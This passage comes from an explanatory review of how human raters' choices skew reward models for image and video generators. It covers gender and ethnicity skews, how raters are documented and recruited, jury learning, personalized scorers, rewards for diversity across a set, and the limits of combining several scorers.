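Cai and colleagues traced a skew from people's choices through the scorers to a trained generator. They analysed the choices on which HPSv2.0 and PickScore were trained, whereas Mannering and colleagues, who did the same for attractiveness, used new participants. Cai and colleagues trained the weights of an existing video generator to score higher on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 or PickScore, in separate runs. Their prompts named an ethnicity and an activity but not a gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". Three vision-language models then labelled the gender and ethnicity of the person in each video by vote, and their gender labels agreed closely with people's.

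They also built two scorers to test cause and effect. They used 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pairing a man with a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in a separate picture. For one scorer they labelled the man as preferred in every pair, and for the other the woman. They also trained both on about 540,000 ordinary pairs from the HPS v2 data.

The second column of the table shows how much higher each scorer rated pictures of men than pictures of women, in standard deviations. The shares of men are converted from Cai and colleagues' gender index, which is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. Before training, 90% of the people in the videos were men.

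| Scorer used for training | Scorer's lean towards men | Men after training |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Labels favouring men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Labels favouring women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are strong evidence that labels can cause a skew in a scorer and then in a generator, because Cai and colleagues changed only the labels. They don't show that real raters have an effect this large, because about 85% of the training pairs pointed the same way by design, and no real group of people would choose so uniformly.

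The evidence linking the scorers' skew to the raters' choices is much weaker. Cai and colleagues found that raters in the HPS v2 data more often chose the man over the woman in 18 of the 26 activities with enough man-woman pairs to compare. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman in 11 of 18. Both results match the direction of the scorers' skew, but the Pick-a-Pic result could be chance, since a fair coin would give 11 or more heads in 18 tosses about a quarter of the time. Outsiders can't make this comparison for HPSv2.1, the scorer that changed the generator most, because its data aren't public.

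In all five rows, the scorer's lean predicts the direction of the change but is a poor guide to its size. Optimizing for HPSv2.1, which leaned only slightly towards women, reduced the odds of a man by a factor of 5.8. Optimizing for the scorer with labels favouring women, which leaned seven times as far, reduced them by a factor of 4.9. If the formula p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) held exactly, with the same β and comparable scales, the larger lean should have produced the larger change. Cai and colleagues measured the leans on still pictures from FLUX, and the scorers may score frames from a video generator differently. An auditor who wants to know what a scorer will do to a particular generator should therefore test it on that generator's own output.

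Even the direction of a skew can change depending on the other scorers in the reward. T2V-Turbo, a published video generator, was trained on HPSv2.1 together with two scorers that measure how well a video matches its text. The share of men in its videos was 92%, up from 88% for the model it was based on. In the experiment above, HPSv2.1 alone lowered the share of men, and Mannering and colleagues also found that faces were more often female after training on HPSv2.1.

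Cai and colleagues' ethnicity results need recalculating before they can be compared across models. They report how far each group's share is from an equal share, but they seem to base the equal share on only the groups that appeared, and the number of those groups varies by model. Each model made 420 videos from prompts that mentioned only "a person". The reported figures convert to 374 videos showing a White person before training, and 364 after training with HPSv2.0, 390 with HPSv2.1 and 371 with PickScore. The paper describes HPSv2.1 as improving the balance for White and Black people, but by this count the videos of White people increased and the videos of Black people fell from five to none.

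These changes are far smaller than the 89.2% that Abdel Magid and colleagues found for HPS v2. Both results can be right, because 89% of the people in the videos were already White, which left little room for an increase, while the noise experiments deliberately started from pictures of other groups. To test whether training weights has the same effect as optimizing noise, researchers would need to take a generator that draws a mixed population from neutral prompts, train it on HPS v2, and count again.

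## Ways to broaden the judgments or limit their effect

Developers can counter skewed judgments at each stage of building a scorer and when using it to train a generator. Some remedies change whose judgments the scorer learns from, while others limit how much the score can influence the generator.

### Recording who judged what

Documentation takes the least work, and most of the other remedies depend on it. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) raised the question of how to document a dataset's annotators, and *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a framework for doing so.

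A full record for a scorer would give the number of raters, where they lived, and how the developer found and paid them. It would include the exact instructions, the source of the rated items, anything the developer removed, the rule for merging answers, and the backbone. Each judgment would also have an anonymous rater ID, so that later developers could give some raters more weight. None of the image scorers described earlier has all of this, although ImageReward has a public rulebook and Pick-a-Pic has IDs.

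*DocReward* (2025) presents a scorer for the layout and style of documents, with labels from three PhD students. The paper says the labels don't depend on the students' cultural backgrounds because the guidelines contain general principles, such as avoiding extremely narrow margins. It also measures how well the three agreed, but that can't show what people elsewhere would choose. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media, also relied on a small group of PhD students. Its developers dropped 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree, so the data leave out cases that divided even this narrow group.

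Nayak and colleagues give a more useful record of who the raters were for CulturalFrames. Raters had to be born in the country they judged, hold its nationality, have spent most of their childhood there, and still live there. The researchers dropped the residence requirement for China to find enough people, so readers know that the Chinese ratings may include emigrants' views.

### Recruiting a wider range of people

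Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured what a wider pool of raters adds. They divided people by gender, age and ethnicity into 30 groups and recruited 23 to 25 raters for each. The 637 raters who remained after careless ones were excluded rated how harmful 1,000 generated images were. The images came from a contest to make generators produce unsafe pictures, and five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each one.

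The trained raters and two automatic classifiers missed many images that the wider pool considered hateful or stereotyped, though the trained raters did better on sexual and violent images. Part of the gap may come from the questions. Raters in the wider pool said how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it, and the researchers used the higher answer. The researchers had no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether training or background made the difference.

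Differences between demographic groups were smaller. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. Simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) of the 450 hateful or stereotyped images that panels of everyone else would pass.

That may overstate the difference on ordinary images, since the researchers favoured images on which the trained raters had disagreed. Each ethnic group also supplied only about six ratings per image, so 100 draws of five ratings mostly repeat the same people's judgments. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen groups of the same size would show how much of the 6% is due to chance.

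People in the same group don't necessarily agree. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was highest for young Black raters, at 1.39, but close to 1 for most groups. After a correction for the number of tests, only results for groups of Black raters remained statistically significant. Recruiting by demographics therefore captures some differences in judgment but misses many others.

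A wide pool of people also can't express a preference when all the options are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, and some of the answers were written to reflect opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely in every country. But almost all of the 21 language models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression when answering the same requests in English, and the models matched only 41% of people's leanings.

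Chance accounts for some of the spread among people. Each participant probably saw only about seven requests for each of the two kinds of value, so someone choosing at random could look traditional or secular. The models' uniformity is still a problem for anyone collecting comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

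They then tried four ways of steering a language model towards particular values, and all four worked better with these varied answers from one model than with ordinary answers from 21 models. They used the same technique to collect 233,319 comparisons in the five countries.

For images, *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* describes a scorer trained on image pairs derived from CulturalFrames, whose ratings come from ten countries. It picked the image that local raters preferred in 83.5% of test pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 68.0% for PickScore and 52.6% for CLIPScore. The new scorer also has a larger backbone than PickScore and learned from the same kind of pairs as the test, so these gaps don't show how much recruiting in ten countries helped. Training the same model on Pick-a-Pic's choices would show how much the raters matter.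 The researchers also removed the 9% of pairs with the closest ratings, and they haven't yet trained a generator on the score.

### Keeping disagreement in the scorer

Developers who recruit a varied pool of raters can still lose that variety if they average the ratings. One alternative is to predict the share of raters who would object, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for personal attacks. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a developer deciding what to do with a comment also needs to know who those raters are.

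Jury learning trains a model to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's label and averages the labels. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the composition that would reverse a decision.

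In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the dataset's makeup would have. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Its error in predicting the overall average label was also lower (0.27 against 0.41), so modelling individuals didn't reduce accuracy.

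The 14% figure shows that the jury's makeup affects decisions, but not that the new decisions are better. When a group has few raters in the data, giving it 31.5 times the weight also makes the outcome depend on predictions about those few people, who may not be typical of the group.

Someone also has to decide how many jury seats each group gets. In the opening example of two groups and two images, image A wins only if group one gets more than 60% of the seats, so whoever fills the jury decides the result. Gordon and colleagues leave this to the developer and describe the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A developer could match the jury to the service's users or give more seats to the people whom abuse targets most. These options rest on different principles, and measuring accuracy can't show which is right. The main advantage of an explicit jury is that outsiders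 can see the choice and object to it.

Language models could in theory stand in for missing raters. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small Gemma model to rate their images as a member of each demographic group would. Its ratings correlated with that group's at about 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention a group. The improvement might come from mentioning any person, rather than from information the model has about the group's views. Comparing its ratings for one group with another group's ratings would test that. Either way, a correlation of 0.23 is too low for the model to replace people.

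### Fitting a scorer to one person

A personal scorer predicts only its own user's judgments, so no one has to choose a jury. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) asked how well a shared aesthetic score fits individuals. They showed 165 people in the United States, mostly from a university mailing list, 100 pairs of photographs each and had them choose the one they enjoyed more in each pair. The photographs came from AADB, a collection that already had average aesthetic ratings.

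The existing ratings predicted 42.7% of the answers on average, with a range of 29% to 57.5% across individuals. This average is low, although the task had three outcomes (either image or no clear preference) and the original raters had answered a different question. Goree and colleagues conclude that the shared scores represent some people's taste significantly better than others'.

The range is weak evidence for this, because chance alone would produce nearly all of it. Each person's figure comes from 80 answers. Even if the shared scores suited everyone equally, we would still expect the highest figure among 165 people to be about 57% and the lowest about 28%.

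Their test of personalization is more convincing. They adjusted a scorer to each person using 20 of that person's answers. Average accuracy didn't change significantly, but the standard deviation in accuracy between people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. Personalization therefore made the scorer more accurate for some people and less accurate for others. Age, gender, race and education didn't significantly predict who would disagree with the shared ratings, so a developer couldn't have fixed the problem by making one scorer per demographic group.

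Goree and colleagues recommend testing such scorers with the people who will use them instead of relying on benchmarks. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (Goree, Domingo and Crandall, 2025), they tried this with a camera app that has no shutter button. The app checks the view once a second and takes a picture whenever an aesthetic scorer's rating passes a threshold, so users quickly see where its ratings differ from their own taste.

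In October 2026, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, got better results by giving each user less to learn. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images for about 500 visual attributes, such as art style and mood. The researchers compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a model to score any image on each one. A user's personal score is then

score = (G₁ + b₁)s₁ + (G₂ + b₂)s₂ + … + (G₅₀ + b₅₀)s₅₀

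Here s₁ to s₅₀ are the image's scores on the dimensions, the G weights are the same for everyone, and the b weights are the user's deviations from them. Training fits both sets of weights to users' choices with the usual loss for comparisons, plus a penalty on large deviations. The penalty keeps the weights for users who have made few choices close to the shared ones.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, realism and colour, with shared weights of 1 and 0.5. Image A scores 2 for realism and 1 for colour, and image B scores 1 and 2. With the shared weights, A scores higher than B, 2.5 to 2. A user whose deviations from the shared weights are −0.8 and +0.5 has weights of 0.2 and 1, and prefers B by 2.2 to 1.4.

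For 631 Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted about 77% of held-out choices, compared with about 70% for shared weights. This result may be somewhat optimistic because Pick-a-Pic's app kept the winning image on the screen, so a user's test pairs can include images that had already won in that user's training pairs.

The researchers then used noise optimization to raise each user's personal score. Using a profile it had built from the user's past choices, GPT-5.5 chose the optimized image over the generator's ordinary output 63% of the time. General scores such as PickScore hardly changed, which suggests that the gain wasn't just better image quality. But none of the 631 users saw the new images. A simple check would be to give GPT-5.5 the wrong user's profile and see whether it still chooses the optimized images more often.

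Bai and colleagues warn that personalization may reinforce biased preferences. Suppose a user mostly picks pictures of light-skinned people. The scorer raises the weights on the dimensions that correlate with light skin, the generator shows such people more often, and the user has fewer chances to pick anyone else. A shared scorer averages out such preferences when they are rare, but not when most raters have them.

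Unlike a shared bias, a personal one affects only one person's pictures, but this advantage shrinks when people publish what they generate. A developer can't easily remove the bias by setting one weight to zero, because each dimension mixes many attributes. The weights can also reveal sensitive facts about the user, so they need the same protection as other personal data.

### Rewarding variety across a set

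All of these scorers rate one image at a time, as does the correction for attractiveness described earlier. A single picture of a doctor can't show that a generator draws doctors of every ethnicity, so a reward for variety has to score a set of images.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, do this by listing the categories that should appear. They score every image in a set on each category, take the best score for each category, and add these up:

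set score = (best score for category 1) + (best score for category 2) + …

Suppose one image scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two categories, and another scores 0.8 and 0.2. The set score is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If the second image scored 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the set score would be 1.8. Adding up each image's scores first would give 1 for all of these images, so the generator would not be rewarded for varying them.

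When every image belongs clearly to one category, the expected set score is the number of categories that should appear among k images:

expected score = sum over categories of [ 1 − (1 − q)^k ]

Here q is the probability that an image shows the category. With five images, a generator that draws one group 80% of the time and four others 5% each would show 1.9 groups on average. An even mix would show 3.4, the highest possible average. Rare groups matter most in training because they are most often missing from a set.

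Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with five categories of perceived race, then generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations. They measured balance on a scale from 0 (all images show one group) to 1 (all groups have equal shares). Balance rose from 0.49 to 0.77, according to a face classifier not used in training. A method that counts how often each group appears reached 0.56. Scores for quality and prompt matching stayed about the same or rose slightly. On FLUX.1-dev, balance rose from 0.39 to 0.58.

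These figures pool all the occupations, and the gains within each one were much smaller. All five groups appeared in 19% of the 16-image sets, up from 9%, compared with the 86% expected if each group were equally likely to appear in each image. The pooled balance can improve even if each occupation keeps a typical face, as long as that face differs between occupations. A user who asks for pictures of one occupation may therefore notice less change than the pooled score implies.

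The method also relies on other people's judgments. CLIP supplied the race scores for training, and the researchers chose the five categories and the goal of equal shares. The method gives no credit for groups outside those categories and can't add a group that the generator never produces. Equal shares make little sense when the prompt implies a particular group. Onoda and colleagues evaluated the images only with automatic measures, so people still need to judge them.

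### Combining several scorers

Developers can also average several scorers, hoping that their errors differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on text. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then built five scorers from each copy, using the same preference data.

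The 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on familiar text, but scorers from different copies disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Scorers from the same copy tended to overrate each other's picks, which shows they shared errors from the original training. Combining five scorers worked better than using one, especially when the five came from different copies.

A standard formula explains why shared errors limit the benefit. If n scorers have errors with the same variance, and any two have correlated errors with correlation ρ, then

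variance of the average's error = (variance of one scorer's error) × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

Averaging five scorers with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20% of the original. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 68%, and even an unlimited number of scorers couldn't bring it below 60%. Averaging doesn't reduce a skew that all the scorers share, so if each one rates a group 0.2 lower, the average is also 0.2 lower.

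Eisenstein and colleagues found that, even with combined scorers, language models wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality. The scorers all had the same weakness, so combining them did not correct it.

Similar problems are likely when image developers combine PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION predictor, which all use a version of CLIP. Replacing HPS v2 with HPSv3 adds a different backbone, but HPSv3 was trained partly on choices from Pick-a-Pic, as PickScore was. Combining scorers in ways that save computing power can make the overlap worse. For example, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attaching several small scoring layers to a single backbone, which means they share the part that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to vary.

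The rule for combining scores matters too. One cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average, so that a generator gains less from outputs on which the scorers disagree. If five scorers give an image 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2, so the image gets 5 and ranks below one that all five rate at 6. This is sensible if the low score reflects a flaw that the other scorers missed. But if the five scorers stand for different groups of people, the rule favours images that everyone finds acceptable over images that most people love but some dislike.

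### The case for one common standard

A single shared scorer has practical advantages. PickScore takes 0.06 seconds per image, while VQAScore takes 2.82. A shared scorer also lets researchers compare generators and repeat old experiments. With 631 personal scorers, one generator could score higher than another for one user and lower for the next. Goree and colleagues criticize average ratings but acknowledge that averaging over many people makes taste a stable problem for machine learning.

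A single standard is also often good enough. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, shared weights achieved about 70% of the improvement over guessing that came from personal weights. Most people dislike a badly distorted hand, and a developer doesn't need a panel of judges to detect one. A single standard is harder to justify when the score shapes everyone's images and people disagree about taste or offence, because the same people's preferences may be overruled every time.

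Recruiting more widely can be expensive. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, or about 45 cents a rating. At that price, collecting 30 judgments on each of ImageReward's 136,892 comparisons would cost about $1.8 million.

Rating can also burden the raters, who in the study were asked to look at pictures chosen as potentially harmful. The researchers hid each image until the rater chose to see it, let people skip images, and pointed them to sources of support. But members of a group are often the best judges of whether a picture demeans it, so broader recruitment can mean asking people to look at insults aimed at them. Developers can limit this by using wide pools mainly for stereotyped or hateful images, where the trained raters missed the most, and smaller pools for sexual images, where the trained raters did better.
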